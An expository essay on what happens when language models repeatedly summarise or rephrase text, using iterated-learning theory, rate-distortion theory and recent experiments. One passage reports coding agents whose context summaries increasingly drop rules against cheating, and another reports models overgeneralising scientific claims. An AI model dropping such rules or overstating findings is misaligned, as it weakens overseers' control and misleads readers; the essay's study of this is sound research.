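Words in a real story are often ambiguous rather than wrong. "The village faced a hard winter" fits either ending. Suppose half of all messages are ambiguous and the other half are 90% reliable. A learner who picks the likelier hypothesis adopts A after every ambiguous message, because the prior favours A. The probability of A settles at 0.92 along the chain, even if the prior for A is only 0.51.

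Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, showed how large this effect can be. In their model, a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes. It is fully regular if all the meanings share a class and fully irregular if each has its own. The learners slightly preferred regularity, so each fully regular language had 1.7 times the prior probability of each fully irregular one. Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, so their combined prior probability was 2.3%.

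When learners picked the most probable language and the noise was 5%, the four regular languages ended up with 58% of the probability if each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three. If learners had instead sampled a language according to its probability, those four would have ended up with 2.3%. The strength of the prior often made no difference to the outcome, which depended on which languages the prior ranked higher. In the journal article that followed, *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths also conclude that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases.

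If repeated summarisation reduces every village story to "A community overcomes hardship by working together", the model's prior doesn't necessarily favour that outcome strongly. A slight bias towards it might be enough, particularly if the summaries are short.

The limited data that each learner sees, which Kirby calls a *bottleneck*, also favours some content over other content. A regular pattern gets through because a learner can reconstruct it from a few examples, while an arbitrary word survives only if the learner happens to hear it. Dowman and colleagues found that irregular forms could persist for meanings that came up often. For summaries, this suggests that an unexpected detail has a better chance if the text keeps returning to it, which fits the argument that repeated compression favours redundant information. The theory that explains convergence to the prior therefore also allows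 some of the source to survive, at least while each text has space to repeat itself.

Ren and colleagues apply this framework to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They consider models that exchange text with one another and models that generate training examples for their successors. They report that experiments with various models support the framework's predictions. When a model trains on its predecessor's output, its weights change and its prior may change with them, whereas in a chain of summaries the weights stay the same.

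### Chains of people and of GPT-4

If chains converge to the learner's prior, an experimenter can use them to measure it. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky tried this in 2007 with people learning functions, which are rules for predicting one quantity from another. Each person's answers served as the next person's examples. The chains moved towards an equilibrium that reflected the learners' biases, as the theory predicted. Others have since used the method to study categories, causes, proportions and everyday quantities.

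Such an equilibrium can be wrong. For example, *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports that people overestimate how long the pharaohs ruled because they apply modern expectations about lifespans to ancient Egypt. A chain of such people can converge smoothly on a false answer, and no one could detect the error from the chain's stability.

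Zhu and Griffiths ran the same kind of chain with GPT-4. In one example, they told the model that a man was 20 and asked what age he might reach. It predicted 65. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and 65, got 51, and put that age into the next prompt. The model predicted 78, the program drew 32, and the chain continued. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question, at temperature 1 because the theory assumes that learners sample their answers. Zhu and Griffiths later identified the model as an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since surpassed.

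For all six everyday quantities, from cake baking times to the length of poems, the most common answers from GPT-4's chains matched those from chains of people. GPT-4 did better than people on the pharaohs. Convergence took an estimated two steps for lifespans and 11 for film takings, which leaves only one step in a 12-step chain to check that the film answers have settled.

The best check on the method used questions about causes. GPT-4 read how many DNA fragments had an active gene with and without a protein, and estimated how strongly the protein and the background conditions each affected the gene. The chains started from four different combinations of strengths, and the distribution of answers settled by the seventh or eighth step. Zhu and Griffiths took the distribution at the final step as GPT-4's prior and tested whether it predicted the model's answers to new questions of the same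 kind. For proteins that activate the gene, predictions from this prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for a flat prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that suppress the gene, the correlations were 0.79 against 0.72, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. Overall, the recovered prior predicts GPT-4's answers reasonably well, but only a little better than the flat prior.

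The experiment with coins is harder to interpret. GPT-4 was shown the results of ten flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads in another 100, and the program used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. Zhu and Griffiths take this as GPT-4's prior and note that it resembles the human one. But a rule that just repeated the observed share would also drift to the extremes, because once all ten flips land heads, the rule predicts 100% heads and every later flip lands heads too. Under that rule, more than half of the chains would be stuck at 0% or 100% after 12 steps. One could describe the rule as Bayesian with a suitably extreme prior, but it works without any belief about coins. To tell whether GPT-4 is applying a prior belief or copying the observed share, one would need to compare the chains with its answers to single questions.

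Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to questions GPT-4 tended to avoid when asked directly. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates can't be checked against correct answers yet, so they depend entirely on the theory's assumptions.

The most important of those assumptions is that language models behave roughly like Bayesian learners when they respond to a prompt. Zhu and Griffiths cite work that supports this but call for further investigation. Even Bayesian samplers can produce a chain that settles away from their prior if they misjudge how reliable the data are. In the village example, if the learners believe the words are 90% reliable when they are only 70% reliable, the chain settles with A at 0.69 instead of 0.8. In the GPT-4 chains, a program generated the data by a rule the experimenters chose to fit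 the description in the prompt. In a chain of summaries, the model also writes the data, and it is unclear how accurately it accounts for its own errors.

### Learners who keep seeing the source

Convergence to the prior also depends on the world giving learners no evidence about which language is correct. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, speakers talk about objects in the world, but how often each object appears does not depend on which language is correct. Perfors and Navarro (2014, *Cognitive Science*) revisited the model without some of its assumptions about the independence of language and world, and found that the languages then depended on the structure of the world as well as on the learners' prior. In their experiments with people, the structure of the things participants had to talk about also shaped the languages that emerged.

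A summariser late in a chain sees only the previous summary of Marta's island, not the original. The village example shows what would change if it also saw some of the original. Suppose the village in the source emptied out (B), and each learner receives one word from the previous learner and one from the source, each 90% reliable. The probability that a sampling learner chooses B then settles at 0.57, compared with 0.2 when learners hear only from each other. If the village in the source recovered, the probability settles at 0.06. The end of the chain now depends on the source, however long the chain is. With three fresh words from the source at each step, the probability settles at 0.93 if B is true.

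In theory, chains of learners who pick the most probable hypothesis also tend towards the prior. Griffiths and Kalish show that a chain of these learners is a special case of stochastic expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that normally fits a model to a fixed set of observations. The method's results then cluster around the hypothesis that best fits both the observations and the prior. Iterated learning has no fixed observations, so its results cluster around the hypothesis with the highest prior probability.

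A software agent that rereads its full log whenever it updates its summary is in this better position. An agent that sees only its running summary and the latest events is in between. The latest events are fresh data, but they may contain no information about early events. In that case, the agent can draw only on its previous summary for that part of the history.

### Inferring a hypothesis and shortening a text

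The theorem does not apply directly to summaries. In the theory, each learner produces new data, and noise can bring back a hypothesis the chain had abandoned, so every hypothesis is reachable from every other. A summariser that never lengthens a text can't get from "A community overcomes hardship by working together" back to the full story of Marta and her seed. If the summariser is also deterministic, a chain that reaches a fixed point stays there. Different sources may therefore end at different fixed points, and the proof no longer guarantees that the final summary is independent of the source.

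Summarising still involves some inference, because models sometimes fill in what a text leaves out. Suppose that in each round a model has a 20% chance of losing the ending of a village story and supplying its own, and that 80% of the endings it supplies describe a recovery. After ten rounds, only 11% of chains have kept the original ending. The rest have an ending the model guessed, and in the long run 80% of the summaries report a recovery, whatever happened in the sources. The chains converge to the model's prior even though the model performs no Bayesian calculation.

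A more cautious summariser would drop the ending, and its chains would settle on something like "A village faced a failed harvest", which is true to the source. The prior would not have influenced the ending, though it may have influenced the decision to drop it. The theory of iterated learning does not cover that decision, because its learners try to work out what is true, and a summariser also has to judge what is worth keeping.

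## What language models do when they process a text again and again

If different sources can end at different fixed points, we next need to find out where real models stop. The summarisation operator is a map on texts, meaning it assigns an output to every text. Rounding a number to the nearest ten is also a map, and it is simple enough to work out completely.

### The rounding example

Rounding 47 to the nearest ten gives 50, and rounding again leaves it at 50. The multiples of ten are the fixed points, and the basin of 50 is the set of whole numbers that round to it, 45 to 54. The rounding rule sets the fixed points, and the chain reaches one or another depending on the starting number. Every result ends in zero, so the zero in 50 gives no information about the starting number, but the five shows that it was between 45 and 54.

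A stable summary could be a similar mixture. In "A community overcomes hardship by working together", the form, a general statement about a group, may come from the operator, while the subject, hardship rather than ambition, comes from the story.

Suppose someone picks one of the hundred whole numbers from 5 to 104 at random. Identifying it takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Rounding leads to one of ten fixed points, each with ten numbers in its basin, so the result carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In general, if chains can end only at K fixed points, then

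I(X₀; X_end) ≤ H(X_end) ≤ log₂ K

A text cannot carry more information about its source than its own entropy, which is at most log₂ K bits if the text must be one of K fixed points. With a single fixed point, the limit is zero. With two, the limit is one bit, but the final text carries only 0.08 bits if 99% of sources lie in one basin.

Rounding settles after one step, and its chains always end at a fixed point. Other rules behave differently:

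| Rule | Chain from 32 | What the end reveals about the start |
|---|---|---|
| Write 50, whatever the number | 50, 50, 50 | Nothing |
| Round to the nearest ten | 30, 30, 30 | 3.32 bits |
| Round to the nearest ten, then subtract from 110 | 80, 30, 80 | 3.32 bits if the number of rounds is known |
| Round to the nearest ten, then add ten, subtract ten or do neither, at random (staying between 10 and 100) | 40, 40, 30 | Less and less, eventually nothing |

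The third rule has no fixed points, only five cycles of two numbers each. Someone who knows which cycle a chain ended in, but not how many rounds it ran, has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the start. This rule also turns 32 into 80 in the first round. The 80 identifies the start as precisely as 30 does, but it is a poor estimate of it.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) describe these possibilities in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. Once the model, prompt and decoding settings are fixed, each move from one text to another has a probability. Some texts are transient, meaning the chain eventually leaves them for good. Others belong to a recurrent class, a group of texts that the chain keeps revisiting once it has entered. A fixed point is a recurrent class with one member. Geng and colleagues prove that another round never increases the divergence between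 two distributions of texts. But every starting text is certain to lead to the same long-run distribution only if there is a single recurrent class and no fixed cycle, and nothing guarantees either for a language model.

### Stability that costs nothing

If the prompt is "Summarise this in at most 50 words" and the model copies any text that is already short enough, every text of up to 50 words is a fixed point, including a bread recipe or a line from a bus timetable. K is then enormous, so the limit of log₂ K bits is barely a constraint. The first round makes all the changes, and later rounds only copy its result.

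At the other extreme, an operator that must remove at least one word each time has only one fixed point, the empty text. Where a real chain stops therefore depends partly on when the model treats a text as short enough.

A simple check is to give the operator an unrelated text of the same length, such as "Marta's grandmother bought the seed from a sailor". If the operator returns both this sentence and x₄ unchanged, the length limit is enough to explain why x₄ was stable. If it rewrites the sentence but leaves x₄ alone, the content of x₄ affects whether the operator changes it, though that effect could still come from the operator's prior.

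A summary that is the same whatever the input is also trivially stable. *MaxIM* proposes to prevent this by rewarding the model, during training, for mutual information between each new summary and its inputs, which are the previous summary and the latest events. A model that copied the previous summary could still score well on this reward, which does not compare the summary with the start of the history.

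### Temperature

Before writing each word, a language model gives every candidate w a score z(w). (The candidates are strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The temperature τ determines how the scores become probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)/τ) / Σ exp(z(v)/τ)

where the sum runs over all candidates v. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model would write "hardship" with probability 0.8 and "adversity" with probability 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 they are 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always writes "hardship".

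Small chances of a change add up over a chain. If a model copies each word of a 30-word summary with probability 0.99, the summary stays unchanged through one round 74% of the time and through ten rounds 5% of the time. We should therefore expect few exact fixed points at ordinary temperatures.

Many experiments also use *top-p* sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, any word with a probability of at least 0.9 becomes the only choice. If every word of a summary reaches that probability when the model summarises it again, the summary is an exact fixed point, even though the decoding is nominally random. This stability depends on the cut-off and might disappear without it.

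### Fifty rounds of rephrasing

Geng and colleagues took the first sentence of 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 BBC news articles. Four models from 2023 or 2024 (GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen) rephrased each sentence 50 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. Each model ran once with greedy decoding and once with sampling at temperature 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

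With greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. The sentences they settled on depended on the model. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue". Llama alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

Sampling produced many more distinct sentences, but not from every start. In the rounds that Geng and colleagues print, Qwen only ever gave the same two sentences about the prologue. Llama's sentence grew from five words to 36. By round 50 the chain had still not settled, and Llama was describing the prologue as "laying a solid foundation that enables subsequent events to unfold". None of this was in the source, which makes it an unusually clear case of a model supplying content from its prior.

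Geng and colleagues extended GPT-4o-mini's sampled chains to 500 rounds, and the average chain produced between 104 and 163 distinct sentences, depending on the collection. In the last 50 rounds, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the chains still produced at least one sentence new to that chain. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. The researchers also estimated a stationary distribution from the first half of each chain, but it predicted the second half less well than the plain frequencies from the first half did. They conclude that the chains had not settled even after 500 rounds.

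Whole paragraphs rarely repeated within 50 rounds, but in a test with 450 paragraphs, individual sentences often did. "Hooray for best friends!" appeared in all 50 rounds of one chain, and "Suddenly, the ghost appears" in 41 rounds of another. A long text can therefore keep changing while some of its sentences stay the same. Those sentences may not be the core of the paragraph, since a short exclamation may survive only because there are few other ways to phrase it.

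Switching prompts between rounds produced more distinct sentences, but some still recurred. The same happened when GPT-4o-mini took turns with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from 2026. A sentence can therefore repeat exactly even when the prompt or model changes between rounds.

### Quiet stretches and long wandering

A text that stays the same for several rounds may still change later. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate a sentence about Elizabeth reading Darcy's letter into French and back. The sentence stayed the same from round 2 to round 10 and included the phrase "a mix of emotions". In round 11 "mix" became "mixture", and in round 19 it changed back. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a story that passed through 50 model instances, with stretches of no change interrupted by rounds of revision. If a text has a 5% chance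 of changing in each round, it will stay the same for ten rounds about 60% of the time.

Wording can also change more than meaning does. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three model instances talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The models included GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of their text, measured by comparing numerical representations of it, stayed close to where it began. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, varied more in meaning. When a single model kept responding to its own output, the meaning of that output also changed quickly at first and then more slowly.

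Raising the temperature did not help. When it rose from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 grew about 36-fold, but the range of meanings within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02 on the researchers' scale. The second figure may be unreliable, because text at such a high temperature can be close to gibberish, and the measuring model may score different pieces of gibberish as similar. Wang and colleagues found that moderate increases in temperature did not break their paraphrasing cycles, and larger increases produced nonsense.

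These were conversations with a memory of earlier rounds, so they resemble summarising less than rephrasing does. But they show that a chain may stay within a small region of meaning even if its wording never reaches a fixed point, which an experimenter would miss by looking only for repeated strings.

### Polishing fifty abstracts

Wu and colleagues studied a current model, GPT-5.5, and found much faster convergence. They used 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and all of them settled within the ten rounds by the threshold described earlier.

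| Setting | Average rounds to an approximate fixed point | Average rounds to a step with no change | Unchanged in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default temperature | 2.42 | 4.66 | 56% |
| Temperature 0 | 1.38 | 2.60 | 92% |

At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts stayed the same for at least one step, but many of them later started changing again. Fifteen abstracts from 2020, run at temperature 0, settled slightly more slowly than the newer ones.

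At the default temperature, the average change in round t followed a curve of the form

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

with an R² of 0.990. The part of the change above the floor shrinks by about 60% per round. The floor of 0.007 represents small edits that continue indefinitely. Wu and colleagues fitted this curve to an average over all the abstracts, so a single abstract may follow a much less regular path.

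Wu and colleagues then asked another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to judge ten chains from the temperature-0 runs. It preferred the final version every time. On a five-point scale, the average score rose from 4.0 to 5.0 for clarity and from 3.5 to 5.0 for scientific style, while technical fidelity stayed at 5.0. The sample is small, and a language model may favour the kind of prose language models write, as the researchers acknowledge.

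The prompt made stability likely by instructing GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number, leave already optimal sentences alone, and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. It also included the paper's original title in every round, so GPT-5.5 always had that part of the source unchanged.

Wu and colleagues do not report how far apart the final versions of different abstracts were, which would show directly whether they had converged. But the fitted changes over ten rounds add up to about 0.17, so a typical final abstract differs from its original by at most roughly that much. Two abstracts on different subjects differ by much more. GPT-5.5 may have moved the abstracts towards a style it tends to produce, but the 50 chains almost certainly ended at 50 different texts, which together could carry all log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits of information about which abstract began the chain.

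### What carries over to summaries

A model that rephrases, polishes or translates a text is supposed to keep the content, so a near-copy is always acceptable and any loss is an accident. A summariser, however, has to leave things out. The speed of convergence in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of how fast summaries settle, and GPT-5.5's faithful abstracts are no evidence that repeated summaries stay faithful.

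Cycles carry over only in part. Wang and colleagues found them in 15-round chains of paraphrasing, polishing, clarification, translation and changes from informal to formal style. They attribute them to the fact that these tasks are reversible: if one sentence paraphrases another, the reverse is also true, so the model can easily go back. Their score for alternation is one minus the average edit distance between each text and the text two rounds earlier, and it ranged from 0.65 to 0.87 across the tasks. (A text that had simply stopped changing would score 1, so the score has to be read together with the distances between neighbouring rounds.)

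Summarising is not reversible while it still shortens the text. Once the text stops getting shorter, summarising it again is much the same as rephrasing it, and a chain could alternate between "A community overcomes hardship by working together" and "By working together, a community overcomes hardship". The results on cycles, temperature and quiet stretches are therefore most relevant to the end of a chain, after most of the content has gone.

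A language model that rephrases a text repeatedly can lose fine detail before it loses the general picture, even when the prompt does not ask for a shorter text. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) describes five rounds of rephrasing hospital notes. Models trained on notes from the fifth round predicted whether patients would return to hospital about as well as models trained on notes from the first. But the models got worse with each round at assigning the correct diagnosis codes, which depends on details.

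### Chains of actual summaries

The closest experiment to iterated summarisation is by Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash to "share the important parts" of a text with the next AI agent, and repeated this for 100 rounds at temperature 1. The prompt set no length limit. One source was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries in a city called Riverside, and they ran 100 chains from it.

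The article contained 26 trackable facts and phrases. On average, about nine remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 rounds. Riverside remained in every chain, the City Council in half of them and the 6–3 vote in 30%. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within a few rounds.

After 100 rounds, the summary was still about libraries in Riverside. It had not turned into a moral about communities, perhaps because the prompt didn't call for one or limit the text to a single sentence. The number of facts levelled off at nine, but this is an average over 100 chains, and it would look the same if individual chains were still changing in ways that cancelled out.

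Tone behaved differently. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different degrees of confidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, with only a slight trace of their original order. An operator can therefore have many possible end points for subject but almost only one for tone, so whether a chain "forgets its source" depends on which property is measured.

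The chains also added formatting. One source text set out three views on data privacy and had no numbered or bulleted lists. On average, the final versions kept fewer than one of the views and contained about one list.

Summaries in working software are less tidy, because new material arrives between rounds. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied coding agents that replace their history with a summary whenever it grows too long. The task began with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary drops a rule, nothing later in the chain restores it, just as nothing restored Marta's name. Some of the increase may arise because only runs with many summaries contribute to the later figures, and those runs may come from models that omit more rules.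 GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary on average and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, planted 20 unusual requirements in a long conversation, such as seven retries instead of the usual three. Of these, 91% survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. Total compression also rose with each round, from 9-fold to 31-fold, so the experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having less space. *ConCise* (2026) describes a system that avoids repeated loss by appending each new conclusion to a list and never rewriting the old ones.

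Lack of space does not fully explain what the coding agents dropped. Salle and colleagues used a prompt that asked for constraints that should persist, but the summaries still left them out. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requests for features but 36% of their instructions about how to work. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, which does not include a rule against cheating.

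## The summariser's standard of what matters as a hidden prior

A coding agent that leaves a rule against cheating out of its summary because it can finish the task without the rule may be applying a standard of what matters that gives the rule little weight. It need not have any false expectation about the rule. Every summariser needs such a standard because it has to leave something out, and a standard can make different stories end the same way, just as an expectation can.

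### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, is the mathematics of compression that loses information. It starts from a *distortion measure* d(x, y), which measures how bad it is to replace text x with summary y. For the island story, one measure might add 1 for each missing fact, so a summary without the widow and the mockery would score 2. Another might add 5 for omitting the mockery alone. The *rate* is the mutual information between source and summary. A detailed summary has a high rate and low distortion, while a moral that is the same for every source has a rate of zero.

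Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, give the standard way of trading one against the other, which is to minimise

I(X; Y) + β E[d(X, Y)]

Here X is the source, Y is the summary and E is the average over both. β sets how much more information the summary may carry to reduce distortion by one unit.

The best summariser follows a simple rule. Let q(y) be the overall probability of summary y across all sources. Then

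P(y | x) = q(y) exp(−β d(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of q(y) exp(−β d(x, y)) over all summaries, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is best, hold q fixed and look at one source x. The quantity to minimise is the sum over y of

P(y | x) × [log(P(y | x) / q(y)) + β d(x, y)]

This equals the divergence between P(y | x) and the rule above, minus log Z(x). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The term log Z(x) does not depend on what the summariser does. At the optimum, q must also match the frequencies that the rule produces.

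When β is zero, the summariser ignores the source and draws its summary from q. When β is very large, it picks the summary with the lowest distortion. At intermediate values, q matters most when several summaries have nearly the same distortion. Nobody has shown that language models follow this rule, but it makes the influences of q and the source explicit.

### Expectation or standard

Suppose the bakery story has two possible summaries, "A town saves its bakery" and "A town quarrels over its bakery", and β is 1. One summariser has q = 0.8 for the rescue and 0.2 for the quarrel, and assigns both summaries the same distortion for this story. It writes the rescue summary 80% of the time. A second summariser has q = 0.5 for each, but its distortion measure adds 1.39 for any summary about a quarrel. Since exp(−1.39) is about 1/4, it also writes the rescue summary 80% of the time.

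If their distortion measures are otherwise the same, the two summarisers behave identically on every source, because the factor of four applies whatever the story. This is true even though we would naturally describe the first as expecting rescues and the second as thinking quarrels less worth reporting. In general, adding any term a(y) to the distortion and multiplying q(y) by exp(β a(y)) leaves every output probability the same, because the two changes cancel.

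The outputs do show how the summariser responds to a change of source. Suppose it favours the rescue over the quarrel by 4 to 1 for the bakery story and by 99 to 1 for a version with no quarrel in it. Any term that depends only on the summary affects both odds equally, so the roughly 25-fold difference must come from how the distortion depends on the source.

It may seem that an experimenter could settle the matter by counting how often each summary occurs, since that is what q means in the theory. This works if the summariser is optimal for exactly the collection of sources in the experiment. But a language model acquired its habits from other texts, and assuming that it is optimal says very little. Rearranging the rule gives

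d(x, y) = −(1/β) log P(x | y) + c(x)

where P(x | y) is the probability of each source given the summary and c(x) is any function of the source alone. For any summariser and any collection of sources, this formula supplies a distortion measure that makes the summariser optimal. Even an operator that writes one moral for everything is optimal if all summaries count as equally good. Michael Gastpar, Bixio Rimoldi and Martin Vetterli published a condition of this form in 2003, while working out when a sender can transmit data without any elaborate coding and still do as well as possible.

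Decision theory has the same difficulty separating beliefs from values. A farmer who gives blight a probability of 0.2, and counts losing the crop to it as 12 times as bad as a wasted precaution, takes the same precautions as one who gives it a probability of 0.5 and counts the loss as 3 times as bad. In both cases, the odds of blight multiplied by the relative loss equal 3. Decision theorists usually separate the two by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever state of the world it occurs in, but they cannot confirm that assumption from the farmer's choices.

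A summariser's preference for certain summaries regardless of the source is therefore part of the prior as defined earlier, even if it comes from a judgement about what matters.

### Feeding the summary back in

Suppose the summariser applies the rule to its own output, with the same q, β and d in every round. Suppose also that summaries and sources are texts of the same kind, and that the distortion is symmetric, so replacing x by y is as bad as replacing y by x. Then the chain has a stationary distribution proportional to q(x)Z(x).

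The proof takes two lines. If the chain is at text x with probability proportional to q(x)Z(x), the probability of being at x and moving to y is proportional to

q(x)Z(x) × q(y) exp(−β d(x, y)) / Z(x) = q(x) q(y) exp(−β d(x, y))

This expression is symmetric in x and y, so the chain moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x, and the distribution does not change. If q is positive and all distortions are finite, any text can follow any other, so every chain approaches this distribution wherever it starts. The distribution depends on q and d but not on the source.

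The factor Z(x) is large when the summariser counts x as a good substitute for many likely texts, so the chain can end at some texts more often than others even when q is flat. For example, suppose three morals, about working together, sharing and ambition, have equal q. Suppose also that β = 1 and that the distortion is 1 between the first two and 3 between either of them and the third. The chain then ends at each of the first two 36% of the time and at the third 28% of the time, because the first two are closer substitutes for each other.

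With two endings, recovery with q = 0.8 and emptying out with q = 0.2, the long-run result depends on how strongly the summariser resists swapping them:

| β times the distortion between the endings | Long-run probability of recovery | Share of the initial gap left after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.88 | Less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.94 | 90% |

The initial gap is the difference between chains that start from the two endings. Bayesian learners who sample, with a prior of 0.8, would settle at 0.8. The more faithful this summariser is in each round, the further from q it ends, though it takes longer to get there. As its faithfulness increases, the stationary distribution approaches one proportional to q², so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. A very faithful summariser rarely changes the ending, but it is about 16 times as likely to replace the less probable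 ending as the more probable one.

Symmetry is a strong assumption for summaries, because a reader may mind leaving out the widow much more than inventing her, or the reverse. The formula still holds if there is a penalty that depends only on the new text, such as a penalty on length, because q can absorb it. It fails if the summariser never lengthens a text, since some moves are then impossible. It is most relevant late in a chain, when the texts have stopped shrinking and the summariser mostly replaces one short statement with another.

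### Four copies of one bit

An example shows how a standard interacts with structure in the source. A source consists of five bits. The first four are copies of one random bit, A, and the fifth is an independent random bit, B. The summary can hold one bit, from which a reader reconstructs all five. Each wrong copy of A adds 1 to the error score, and a wrong B adds w.

If the summary keeps A, the reader gets the first four bits right and guesses B, for an average loss of w/2. If it keeps B, the reader guesses A and gets all four copies wrong half the time, for an average loss of 2. The summariser should therefore keep A when w is below 4 and B when w is above 4. Combinations such as "both bits are 1" never beat the better of these two options, and match it only when w is 4.

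With k copies of A in the source, the summary flips from A to B when w, the weight the summariser gives B, equals k. An experimenter who could set w precisely could use the flip point to measure redundancy in the source. If w is fixed but unknown, the experimenter can vary k instead to find bounds on w. For example, if the summariser keeps B when A occurs three times and keeps A when A occurs four times, w must be between 3 and 4. A single summary shows only which of k and w is larger.

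Mutual information would not reveal the choice, because either summary carries exactly one bit about the source. The natural-latent conditions would reveal it, because A is an exact natural latent over the first four positions (each of them reveals A, and nothing else connects them), while B occurs in only one place. A summariser with w = 5 would discard A, the only pattern in the source, and still be optimal by its own standard.

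The argument that repeated compression keeps abstractions therefore assumes that the summariser gives roughly equal weight to the parts of a text. The parts of a story rarely matter equally. In the island story, the hardship might appear in four scenes and Marta's vindication in one. A reader who thinks the vindication matters more than the four hardship scenes together would want the summary to keep it. If a chain of summaries drops it, the reason may be that it appears in only one scene or that the summariser gives it little weight.

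### Relevance to something else

The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000, avoids choosing a distortion measure by hand. Instead, one chooses a variable V that the summary should help to predict, and minimises

I(X; Y) − β I(Y; V)

A good summary keeps the source's information about V and discards as much of the rest as possible. This is rate-distortion theory, with distortion measured as the divergence between a reader's forecast of V given the summary and the forecast they would make given the full source. The average divergence is I(X; V) − I(Y; V), and the summariser cannot affect the first term.

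The standard has not disappeared, because somebody has to choose V. In the five-bit example, three reasonable choices give three different answers:

| What the summary should help to predict | Information from keeping A | Information from keeping B |
|---|---|---|
| The bit B | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The whole source | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One of the five positions, picked at random and named to the reader | 0.8 bits | 0.2 bits |

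The number of copies matters only in the last row. A and B count equally when the goal is to predict the whole source, because four copies of a bit contain no more information than one.

Wentworth's theory can be read as choosing V to be whatever happens far away. A story has no obvious equivalent. V might be the next chapter, the author's purpose or a question a teacher will ask, and the best summary might be different for each.

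### What models' summaries favour

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined how language models treat the scope of a claim as dispensable. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source abstracts and articles. A conclusion counted as generalised if it dropped the quantity or group it applied to, moved a result from the past tense into the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that weekly dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

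Peters and Chin-Yee found generalised conclusions in 20 of 100 medical abstracts. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the count was 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, 46 for DeepSeek, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 for Claude 2. No Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was twice theirs. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

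The errors were mostly overgeneralisations. ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusion of 48 of the 80 abstracts that had stayed within their data, and narrowed only 3 of the other 20. Shortening a text tends to widen its claims because the words that limit them are easy to cut, but it doesn't have to. Experts who summarised 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch* generalised about as often as the articles themselves. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher than in the experts' summaries. These experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have generalised more often.

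Peters and Chin-Yee suggest two possible causes of overgeneralisation in models' summaries. Scientists often overgeneralise, so models may have learned to do the same from their training text. Training on human ratings may also reward confident answers that apply widely. The first cause would raise the prior probability of broad claims, and the second would reduce the weight given to qualifications. If the preference for broad claims is the same for every source, we cannot tell from summaries alone which cause is responsible.

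Their temperature results also do not separate the summariser's expectation from its standard of what matters. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. But in the optimal rule, lowering the temperature raises q(y) exp(−β d(x, y)) to a higher power, which strengthens both the expectation and the standard.

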